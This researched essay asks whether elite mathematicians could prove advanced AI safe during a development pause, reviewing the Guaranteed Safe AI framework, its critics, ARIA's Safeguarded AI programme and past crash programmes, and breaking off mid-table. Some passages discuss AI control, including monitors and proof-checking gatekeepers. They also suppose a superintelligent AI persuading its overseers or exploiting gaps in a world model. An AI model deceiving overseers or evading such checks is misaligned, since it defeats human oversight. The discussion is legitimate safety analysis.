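# Can mobilizing elite mathematicians deliver AI safety guarantees within a development pause?

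## What is the proposal, and what do its terms mean?

Some AI leaders and safety advocates want to gather the world's best mathematicians to prove that advanced AI systems are safe, and to halt the development of more powerful systems while they work. The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and its chief executive in 2022. On the company's podcast of 15 March 2022, the presenter Hannah Fry asked him whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause" at any point. He answered "Potentially", according to the transcript in a forum post, *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022). He had always imagined a "gray zone" shortly before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can). Near that zone, he said, the best course might be to stop pushing the systems' performance, analyse them in minute detail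 and "maybe even prove things mathematically about the system", so that its builders know its limits. He wanted "all the world's greatest minds" on the problem and gave the example of Terence Tao, who holds the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Hassabis had already told Tao that this work was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He called the gathering "Avengers assembled", after the comic-book superhero team.

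Hassabis's remark is a few sentences long and hedged with "maybe" and "might". He did not say how long the pause would last, who would have to stop, or which statements the mathematicians would prove. He did describe some signs of the approaching zone: a system has a truly original idea, produces a scientific theory that holds up, or picks its own problem to solve. One reader of the transcript asked whether he meant a pause at DeepMind or everywhere, and why anyone should wait for the strange period to begin if the work mattered so much. Another doubted that Google, which owns DeepMind, would let him stop anything once a lot of money was at stake.

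That last doubt has grown, since Hassabis no longer runs the company. In August 2026 he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory, as the Free Press Journal reported in *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Hassabis still favours some means of slowing down. In July he proposed a US-led standards body that would vet the most capable models and could slow the industry if needed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. When Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis said the details needed work but the "direction is correct", as Hindustan Times reported in *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

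### The fellowship plan

In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, the safety advocate Greg Colbourn (2023) suggested paying such people about $5 million each to spend a year on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. The offer might go to every Fields medallist, or to anyone whom a panel of leading alignment researchers would pick for a "dream team". Contracts could be as short as three months, and the money could run as high as $1 billion. Fellows would be paid for their time and effort even if they found nothing, though Colbourn also floated a further $5 million for whoever solved a well-specified sub-problem.

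The plan would begin with a two-week retreat, to which candidates would bring their families. They would spend the first week reading and the second talking to alignment researchers, and those who showed real interest would be offered a longer sabbatical. Their employers might need to be paid too. Colbourn imagined giving $5 million to the University of California, Los Angeles, in addition to $10 million for Tao, who works there. He thought newcomers could catch up quickly because the field was so young, and that a week with a standard reading list might be enough. He also acknowledged that the scheme might fail, because fellows could produce clever but irrelevant research, or could come to want wealth and leave to build more powerful AI.

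Colbourn wrote the proposal between November 2021 and November 2022 and was about to publish it when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's charitable fund had been a large backer of AI safety, and it seemed a bad moment to propose spending enormous sums. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and GPT-4. By the time Colbourn posted the document, on 30 March 2023, he had decided that it was too late for the fellowships to be the best option and that a worldwide moratorium on AGI development was more urgent. The text, unedited since the previous November, describes a moratorium as harder than the fellowships. No funder had taken up the plan or its two-week retreat. In a later comment under the post, Colbourn was more sceptical of the plan, partly because safety from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might be impossible. He wrote that people could turn to a "Manhattan Project"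 for alignment once a moratorium was in place.

So Colbourn came to agree with Hassabis that the pause should come first and the great minds second, but he disagreed about the timing. Hassabis would wait for the gray zone, while Colbourn feared that no warning would be clear enough to show that it had begun.

### What a neural network is

The systems in question are neural networks. The Weizmann Institute's *Getting into the "mind" of the machine* describes these as computational tools that learn patterns and rules from data and apply them to inputs they have not met before. Underneath, a network is a long list of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. A very small one fits on a line. It takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, computes

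*a* = max(0, 2*x* − 1) and *b* = max(0, 1 − 2*x*),

and outputs *a* + *b*. The 2s and 1s are its weights, and "max(0, …)" means that negative results become zero. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, does arithmetic of broadly this sort through many layers and with many billions of weights.

Training sets the weights. Suppose the small network should output 0.5 when *x* is 1, but it outputs 1. Its error is 0.5, which is squared to give a penalty of 0.25. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.1 would increase the penalty to 0.36, while lowering it to 1.9 would reduce the penalty to 0.16, so training lowers the weight. In general, each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the penalty, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the penalty changes with that weight, and *η* is a small step size. A computer repeats this for every weight over a huge number of examples.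 For a language model, the basic example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is whatever comes next.

Engineers choose the recipe, the data and the penalty but not the individual weights, so the result does not read like an ordinary program, in which a programmer wrote each line for a reason and can usually say what it was. The builders of Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, could have explained the entire meaning of each number inside it, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the companion website to a book that warns against building superintelligence. The page estimates that all research on the insides of modern AI has produced less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, though it says nobody calculated the figure. The page comes from campaigners, but its underlying point is not controversial.

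The company that trained a network can inspect every weight and follow every multiplication, but it is hard to say what the numbers mean. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026), Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, asked how anyone can tell what a network has learned or how it reaches its decisions, given only the "pile of numbers" inside it.

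### How a proof differs from a test

Developers mostly find out what a network does by testing it, but tests can miss errors. Suppose someone claims that the output of the small network above never exceeds 0.9, and tests this at *x* = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The largest output is 0.8, so all nine tests pass. But the claim is false, because the output at *x* = 0 is 1.

The weaker claim is that the output never exceeds 1. If *x* is at least ½, then *b* is zero and *a* is 2*x* − 1, which is at most 1. If *x* is less than ½, then *a* is zero and *b* is 1 − 2*x*, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many allowed inputs, so the argument is a proof and further testing could add nothing.

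More tests would have caught the false claim here, but the number of possible inputs soon grows too large to test them all. A picture of 20 by 20 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2⁴⁰⁰ forms, a number with 121 digits. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Massachusetts, considers testing crucial for finding failures but says it "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". Proofs are attractive because they can establish this.

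A few terms follow from this. A *specification* is the exact mathematical statement of the property that a system is meant to satisfy; in the example it is "the output is at most 1". *Formal verification* means proving, by mathematical or automated reasoning, that a system meets its specification for every allowed input. A *safety guarantee* is a proved statement that a system keeps to a stated property under stated assumptions. Its general shape is

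if *A* holds, then for every input *x* in *X*, *S*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true,

where *f* is the system, *X* the set of allowed inputs, *S* the specification and *A* the assumptions. Even the small network needs an *A*. The proof above treats the arithmetic as exact, and real computers round their numbers. For a claim about effects in the physical world, *A* has to include a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings.

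The word "safety" in "safety guarantee" can mislead, because the proof covers only *S*. In an April 2025 episode of the same podcast, Fry asked the DeepMind researcher David Silver about an AI that helps its user to get healthier by lowering their resting heart rate. She pointed out that a heart rate of zero would be an excellent score. A mathematician could prove that such a system meets its specification even if it kills the user. Silver answered that people's feedback should keep correcting the measure. That may well be sensible engineering, but it leaves a mathematician with no fixed *S* to prove.

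### Three claims in one

The proposal consists of three claims: leading mathematicians will agree to do the work, the work is mathematical and so needs their talents, and they can finish it before the pause ends. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

Recruitment looked doubtful in 2022 and looks much better now. Colbourn gave examples on both sides. Huawei had hired four Fields medallists, but they kept working on topics close to their earlier research. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that only an irresistible technical puzzle would draw him into alignment, but he began working on it after OpenAI made him a serious offer. By late 2025 the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute was running a *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, on the premise that "many mathematicians want to contribute". In July 2026 Tsimerman announced that he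 would join OpenAI and called AI safety the most important issue of our time, as Nichols (2026) reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. By September he had co-founded an AI safety research institute.

That same month, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president to warn about the speed of AI development. Green (2026) announced the letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, a guest post on Tao's blog. Tao added that he supported it but could not sign because he had collaborated with the AI industry. The letter suggests that mathematicians of this rank can be interested in AI safety, though signing is a much smaller commitment than changing fields, and it doesn't show how many would do so. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to plans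 like Colbourn's on the grounds that celebrated geniuses from other fields "probably do not know where the real difficulties are". The evidence on whether they would be good at the work comes from what leading theorists have produced after switching to it.

Some researchers and funders think mathematics could help solve the problem. Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, calls mathematics "critical" to understanding the foundations of a technology rigorously. Britain's research agency ARIA takes a similar view and is spending public money on 15 exploratory projects, with up to £500,000 for each. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* suggests that combining scientific world models with proofs may be the answer. RESI, two of whose three founders are cryptographers, appeals to the history of cryptography. People repeatedly invented ciphers, broke them and patched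 them, until researchers defined security exactly and built schemes that met the definition under explicit assumptions.

Cryptography is a good precedent, but for something slightly different from what Hassabis described. Cryptographers design their schemes so that they can prove things about them. Hassabis spoke of proving things about "the systems that you're building", which are trained networks whose weights no one designed. RESI wants new systems that are safe by design, which would be a larger undertaking than analysing the existing ones. In the same interview, Hassabis also said that an AI will need something like a value system, and that if its goal is to keep humans happy, somebody must say which humans and what happiness means. He wanted philosophers and sociologists to do that. If he is right, a good part of *S* lies outside mathematics. The evidence on the rest comes from what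 formal verification has achieved on real networks and from theorems about its limits.

The claim about time depends on how long the pause lasts. A *development pause* is a period in which the training of more capable AI systems stops, by one company's choice or by agreement. Researchers could still study and use existing models. Proposed pauses range from a few weeks at a single company to decades under an international treaty, and an open letter in March 2023 asked for six months. A year of Colbourn's fellowships would fit within only the longer of these. When RESI addresses whether its approach is fast enough, it begins with "It has to be", which expresses a need. It adds that foundational fields can move quickly once the right people converge on the right questions, but concedes that foundations take time to mature. The history of *crash programmes*, which are large, concentrated and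 time-limited efforts to reach a set goal, is some guide to how often such hopes come true.

Since Hassabis spoke, AI systems have become able to "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", in the words of a declaration by 25 Fields medallists that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that software can also check proofs step by step, so a team can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and trust the combined result. Both tools could greatly shorten the work once there is an exact statement to prove, but Tsimerman says "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence".

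## What would a safety guarantee have to prove?

To prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe, mathematicians need an exact statement of what "safe" means, and none has been agreed. The fullest account of the form it might take is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier has to show that the system keeps to the specification as long as the world model is accurate. The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation or, more weakly, an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing time.

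### The three parts

Engineers could plausibly write all three parts for an AI that controls an electricity grid. The world model would contain the equations for power flow, the range of possible demand and the ways lines can fail. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The verifier would then have to show that the frequency stays within those limits for every pattern of demand in the range.

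A general-purpose assistant operates in a much larger environment. Its outputs reach other computers, markets, laboratories and people who may act on them, and the world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where the assumptions are hidden in the training data, to level 5, where no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read is at level 1. A set of cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model with a proof that it faithfully simplifies the laws of physics is at level 4.

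They doubt that people could write an accurate enough model of human users or the world economy by hand, so AI would have to help. They also point out that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI. To avoid needing such a model, they propose listing a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and having the verifier check the specification against all of them.

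The obvious specification for an assistant, that it does no harm, would be hard to prove because "harm" is vague at the edges and whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. A specification could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A measurable proxy for harm might work in normal conditions but fail once a capable system optimises for it, as with the heart rate example in David Silver's podcast interview.

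Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a sample specification for harm. In simplified form it is

P(someone comes to harm if the AI acts, but not if it does nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

The formula is short because it relies on separate definitions for the difficult parts, namely what counts as harm and what the world model predicts in each of the two cases. It also misses harm that the AI fails to prevent. If a medical AI lets a patient die whom it could have saved, the formula counts no harm, because the patient would also have died if the AI had done nothing.

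The verifier is the part closest to ordinary mathematics. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale from 0 to 10, ordinary tests reach levels 1 to 3, and automated searches for failures reach 4 and 5. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the tester can calculate how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked. A level 9 verifier is *sound*, meaning it never certifies a false property, and it gives a true upper limit on the probability of failure. At level 10, a person can also read and check the proof.

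The framework does not require anyone to understand the network. The verifier can examine each output before it takes effect, and the world model may be simpler than the system that acts in it. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues call it an empirical question whether the same holds in other domains. This seems likely to hold for a power grid and much less likely for an assistant that advises a government, since verifying even one piece of advice would require a proof about what people will do with it.

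### From weak guarantees to strong ones

People use "provably safe" for very different statements. The table lists five of them, ordered roughly by how close they come to ruling out a catastrophe.

| Guarantee | What the proof would establish | New formal object |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness of an image classifier | Every picture within a small distance of a given one gets the same label | A measure of distance between pictures |
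| Correct surrounding software | The ordinary code around a network does what its specification requires, on every input | An exact meaning for each instruction in the code |
| A bound on one behaviour for one prompt | The chance that a model answers this prompt with a forbidden text is at most *δ* | A rule that decides which texts count as forbidden, and a probability for each answer |
| A bound over all prompts | The same limit holds for every prompt that a user could enter | A set of all allowed prompts, and a rule for forbidden texts that works in every context |
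| No catastrophe in the world | The chance that using the system leads to a catastrophe within *T* years is at most *δ* | A world model, a definition of catastrophe and a time limit |

*Local robustness* means that small changes to a given input do not change a network's answer. The answer can still be wrong: a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign passes if it makes the same mistake on all slightly altered versions of the image. A proof about the software surrounding the network can be just as exact and far more useful, for example if it shows that nobody can log in without valid credentials, but it does not establish what the network will do.

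Bounding the rate of forbidden answers to a single prompt takes only basic statistics. If a tester runs the same prompt three million times and sees no forbidden answer, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million, because (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This method can't support a claim about all prompts because, as with the 20-by-20 pictures, there are far too many to test. Dalrymple's main complaint about the tests AI companies run before a release is that they cover a finite list of questions, while users can ask anything and build programs that call the model repeatedly.

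If a proof limited the chance of a forbidden answer to one in a million for every prompt, a service that handles a billion prompts a day could still give up to 1,000 forbidden answers a day, on average. A rule about texts also cannot easily capture harm that depends on what happens afterwards. For example, each answer in a series might be harmless, but together they might explain how to build a weapon. Dalrymple accepts that properties of inputs and outputs are enough to define robustness against hostile inputs, "but not any physical kind of safety". The last row of the table therefore needs a world model, and most of the disagreement about guaranteed safe AI is about that row.

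### If the world model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that an AI system will cause serious harm with a probability of at most one in a million, provided that the world model is right. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. In that case, the proof says nothing about what the system will do, so the safe assumption is that harm is certain. The total is

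P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000099,

or about 1%. A proof a thousand times stronger, with a limit of one in a billion, would leave the total at about 1%. A far cruder proof, with a limit of one in a thousand, would give about 1.1%. Cutting the chance of a wrong model to 0.1%, on the other hand, would reduce the total to about 0.1%. So beyond a certain point, better proofs add almost nothing until the model improves.

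A wrong model does not always lead to disaster, but any estimate of how often it does would need its own evidence, which the proof cannot provide. If it did so only one time in a hundred, the total risk would be about one in 10,000. That low rate would be especially hard to defend for a capable system that is searching for ways to achieve a goal, because the plans it rates highest may be the ones that exploit a gap in the model. The 1% chance that the model is wrong is also someone's judgement, so the final figure depends on opinion as well as on the theorem.

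Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of the calculation for systems that act repeatedly. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proved specification will hold in the real world for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an *ε* of 1% and 100 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99% over the same 100 steps would require an *ε* of about one in 10,000.

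They therefore suggest giving a system permission to run for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Monitors would watch for signs that the world model had stopped matching reality, and a simpler backup system would take over if it did. The backup could not switch everything off, since a self-driving car on a motorway still has to be steered. These precautions are sensible and make the proof more useful, but they work only if the monitors detect the mismatch before the harm is done.

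### The case for proofs

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro think the effort is unavoidable. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A superintelligent AI might talk its overseers into almost anything, but it cannot prove a false theorem. People could therefore have an untrusted AI search for a proof and a small, trusted program check it. For Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, such a checker takes only 300 lines of code.

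Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect anyone to verify a large language model directly, because its insides look "far too messy". In their plan, neural networks discover useful algorithms, and other AI systems then extract those algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code. Each program comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and the hardware runs only programs that have one. They give the example of a terrorist trying to use AI to make and spread a virus. The design software, computer chips, DNA synthesis machine and drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attacker would have to get past all of them.

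In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success with the extraction step. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. Tegmark's team then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. Tegmark called it a toy example. The result is encouraging, but the team could use the known definition of addition as the specification, and nobody has a comparable definition of what a language model has learned.

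Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle, and they use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue for that claim. According to the theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the assumptions. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful hostile AI may well find.

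The argument's conclusion is too strong. The theorem implies only that the property fails in *some* structure that fits the assumptions, and that structure may not be the real world. For example, an incomplete description of a lock might not rule out opening it with a magnet, even if no magnet opens the actual lock. The conclusion does hold for a completely described computer with a finite number of states, where undecidability (the existence of questions that no algorithm answers correctly for every input) is not an obstacle in principle. But the shortest proof could still be too long for anyone to find. The more practical part of the argument is better. A clean test record is weak evidence of safety against an intelligent adversary, because the adversary will look for whatever the testers missed.

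Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend starting with properties that are easy to state. They would secure computers, cryptography and critical infrastructure before trying to formalise a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct". They concede that an AI able to turn all of its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, and some researchers think that would be too late. They propose instead having a second AI read the first one's network.

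### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs are about symbols, while the threats people worry about are in the physical world. His best example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its code. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

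The biological threats look much harder to model than a landing. Dickson considers what it would take to prove a new DNA sequence harmless. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed data about the body's initial state. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

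Dickson also asks how a machine's owner would know that the proof describes *this* machine, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Somebody would have to keep inspecting the hardware. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet would find it even harder to check, since they cannot see which system is answering.

He expected AI to help with finding proofs but saw little sign that it would help as much with models and specifications. AI has since proved many theorems, as he expected. This makes his concern about models and specifications more important, because when proofs become easy to produce, most of the remaining errors will be in the statements and assumptions that people choose.

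Dickson had written that most advocates of the framework hope to guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Supporters replied that this was a stronger claim than theirs. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who later joined ARIA, pointed out that the framework does not promise a failure rate of zero and that a specification can include probabilities. The correction is fair, but a proved probability of harm depends on the world model just as much as a proof that the probability is zero.

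Another reply is to restrict the domain. A commenter under Dickson's post objected that nobody needs to simulate a human body, because the actual proposal was for a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues list similar goals, such as AI chips that work only in one place or stop working after a set date. These goals look much more achievable, and Dickson's simulation argument does not apply to them, but they guarantee less. A synthesiser that blocks every sequence on a list of known pathogens could still make a dangerous virus that an AI had just invented.

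One way to keep the broader goal is to use a conservative world model, which allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps more, instead of predicting exactly what will happen. If the system is safe under all of those possibilities, it is safe in reality. Engineers can do this for a bridge by assuming a heavier load than it will ever carry, but it is hard to do for people. Suppose the model allows a person to react in any way to a chatbot's answer. Some of those reactions are violent, so the verifier cannot approve any answer. It can approve useful answers only if the model rules out some reactions, and the model could be wrong to rule them out.

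*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the framework's co-authors, presents the approach as suited to AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on the post asked how one would build a conservative model of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. This is the right question, and the framework paper has no worked answer to it. Another commenter called it "risible" to claim that useful conservative models are feasible, while a third thought the plans for securing software were worth keeping.

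Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defence, arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so others can challenge them. This is a real advantage over a vague assurance from a company. They add that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to stop it. That does not quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the effects of only one plan that works, whereas a proof has to cover every plan the system might choose.

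Some critics want to keep formal verification as one tool among several. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), for example, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes it but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim".

### What ARIA's programme has delivered

ARIA, the British research agency, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to build such guarantees. Dalrymple was its first director. In Dalrymple's original plan of early 2024, frontier models (the most capable general AI models of the day) would help experts write world models and specifications, and would search for proofs. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system operate only after a small, trusted program had checked its proof. The programme had to demonstrate this in only one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials.

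The larger hope was to persuade rival AI developers to use powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. Dalrymple thought they might agree if this route could reduce the risk to an acceptable level in under 15 years and earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would. Even this optimistic plan allowed far more time than the six-month pause requested in the March 2023 open letter.

ARIA's first call offered £3.5 million for theory (ARIA, 2024). ARIA now lists 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the projects are intended to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Nine more teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop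 safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to one non-profit to develop the machine learning.

ARIA cancelled that £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each recent frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial progress would probably supply most of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop, and that more likely than not, no applicant would have won. The money went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

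ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. On its current *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA explains that it changed course because AI had advanced so fast that it could no longer assume dangerous systems would stay out of public hands. This matters because a gatekeeper protects people only from the systems it controls. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework paper, took over as director. In the new programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely" to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

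Cybersecurity is a reasonable choice because it needs much less of a world model. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. ARIA has set aside £20 million for verified critical software, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, and is funding eight projects, ranging from software that contains AI agents to code used on millions of Android phones. A further call offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, *ARIA*. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group attacks what they build. All of this work belongs in the row for surrounding software in the table above. Verified software could make it harder for an AI to break out of a computer or into one, but it would not limit what the AI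 does with the access it has.

In August 2026, ARIA moved "Mathematics for Safe AI", the research area to which the programme belongs, into a broader portfolio, "Trust Everything, Everywhere". In a note added to Dalrymple (2023), the area's founding document, ARIA says that the area's remit continues in full and that no active funding was affected. The move was therefore mostly administrative, but earlier changes of direction were substantial and took the programme away from guarantees about AI systems in the physical world.

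The programme has mostly produced groundwork so far. ARIA's programme page features one result, from a team working on medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of the supply process, and identified promising uses for AI with guarantees. It is now building and testing tools with industrial partners. The cybersecurity projects have just begun, and Ammann still describes the general toolkit as something to be built. ARIA has not announced any AI system that runs in the real world with a proved limit on the harm it can cause, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

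## What decided whether past crash programmes succeeded?

A government that thought the danger from AI was close could spend hundreds of times as much as ARIA. People who hope for this often have the Manhattan Project in mind, as Colbourn did. Whether more money and better researchers would help depends on the problem, and seven large programmes offer some evidence about which problems can be solved this way. The Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed reached their main goals, or nearly did. America's War on Cancer, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) missed theirs.

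Whether the programmes succeeded depended more on what researchers knew at the start, how clearly anyone could tell success from failure, and how quickly experiments exposed mistakes than on cost, staff or duration.

### Four programmes that reached their goals

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. When the US Army took charge of the bomb work in 1942, physicists already knew that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, and they could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need, but they did not have the material. The army built plants to make both enriched uranium and plutonium, because nobody was sure which would work, and tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945. The project cost $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal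 Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The original estimate was about $148 million. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, most of whom built or ran factories.

The Manhattan Project learned quickly that one of its bomb designs would not work. In 1944, measurements on the first plutonium from a reactor showed that it would start to fission too early in the planned gun-type bomb. Los Alamos dropped that design within weeks, reorganised around a different one and tested it a year later.

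Apollo started with more established science and technology, since Newton's mechanics were almost three centuries old and large rockets already flew. It had a clear goal, which was to land Americans on the Moon and bring them back safely. Congress funded the programme in 1961 and the first landing came in July 1969. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost at $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 fiscal years, and NASA and its contractors employed about 400,000 people at the peak. NASA tried each difficult step before relying on it. Gemini crews practised docking in Earth orbit, Apollo 8 circled the Moon, and Apollo 10 flew the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. A fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, and NASA spent 21 months on changes before it flew another crew.

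The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years. Biologists had had a workable reading method since 1977, so the job was mostly to make it cheaper and faster. Success meant at most one error in 10,000 letters, and a laboratory could check its accuracy by reading the same stretch again. Teams practised on the smaller genomes of yeast and a worm. About 2,800 researchers took part, and they finished in 2003, two years early, for about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The project counted as finished even though the methods of the time could not read about 8% of the genome, which other scientists filled in only in 2022.

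Operation Warp Speed looks like the best precedent for a short pause, but it depended on earlier research. The US government announced it in May 2020, and regulators authorised two Covid-19 vaccines that December. Scientists had already been working on messenger-RNA vaccines for decades, and studies of related coronaviruses had shown them which viral protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. The first volunteer received a trial dose two months before the programme existed. The government spent more than $10 billion in 2020, backed six vaccines of three types, and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The trials produced clear results within months. In Pfizer's trial of over 43,000 people, 162 in the placebo group fell ill, compared with eight in the vaccinated group. The programme fell far short of its target of delivering 300 million doses by January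 2021.

### Three that missed

President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and Congress authorised $1.6 billion over three years. Campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. When the Act passed, biologists did not know what turned a healthy cell into a cancerous one, and many wrongly suspected that viruses caused most human cancers. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort to cure cancer to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws. "Cancer" covers many diseases, so no single experiment could show that anyone had cured it, and a trial of one drug could take years.

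The National Cancer Institute spent more than $100 billion over the following four decades. The money did a great deal of good, but far more slowly than promised. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because people smoke less. Doctors now cure most children with leukaemia, where they could measure remission within weeks.

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about $400 million. Its central institute, with up to about 100 researchers, aimed to build computers that could reason and converse. They would run on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws the conclusions. The project had a precise measure of progress, the number of logical inferences a machine made per second, and its last machines passed 100 million, the lower end of the original target. But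 this measure was a proxy for a goal no one could define, and nobody knew how to get from fast inference to understanding a sentence. Ordinary computers caught up in speed, few companies wanted the special ones, and the government eventually offered the software for free.

SDI began in March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan gave a speech asking scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The plan called for satellites, sensors and interceptors to shoot down a massive Soviet attack. By 1993 it had cost $30.4 billion, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Congress granted on average 29% less than the programme requested, but the programme's managers kept planning for full funding. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed its goal to stopping limited strikes, and in May 1993 the defence secretary announced the "end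 of the Star Wars era".

Two former directors of the programme defended the spending that year in an article reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023). The institute credits SDI with preparing the technology for today's missile defences, though it acknowledges that SDI "was never deployed". GAO expected the work to produce 97 commercial products by the end of 1993, including software for cooling computer chips. SDI is not a clear failure, because the Soviet Union dissolved before anyone had to decide whether the full system was possible.

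| Programme | Known at the start | Definition of success | Feedback | Scale | Main goal met? |
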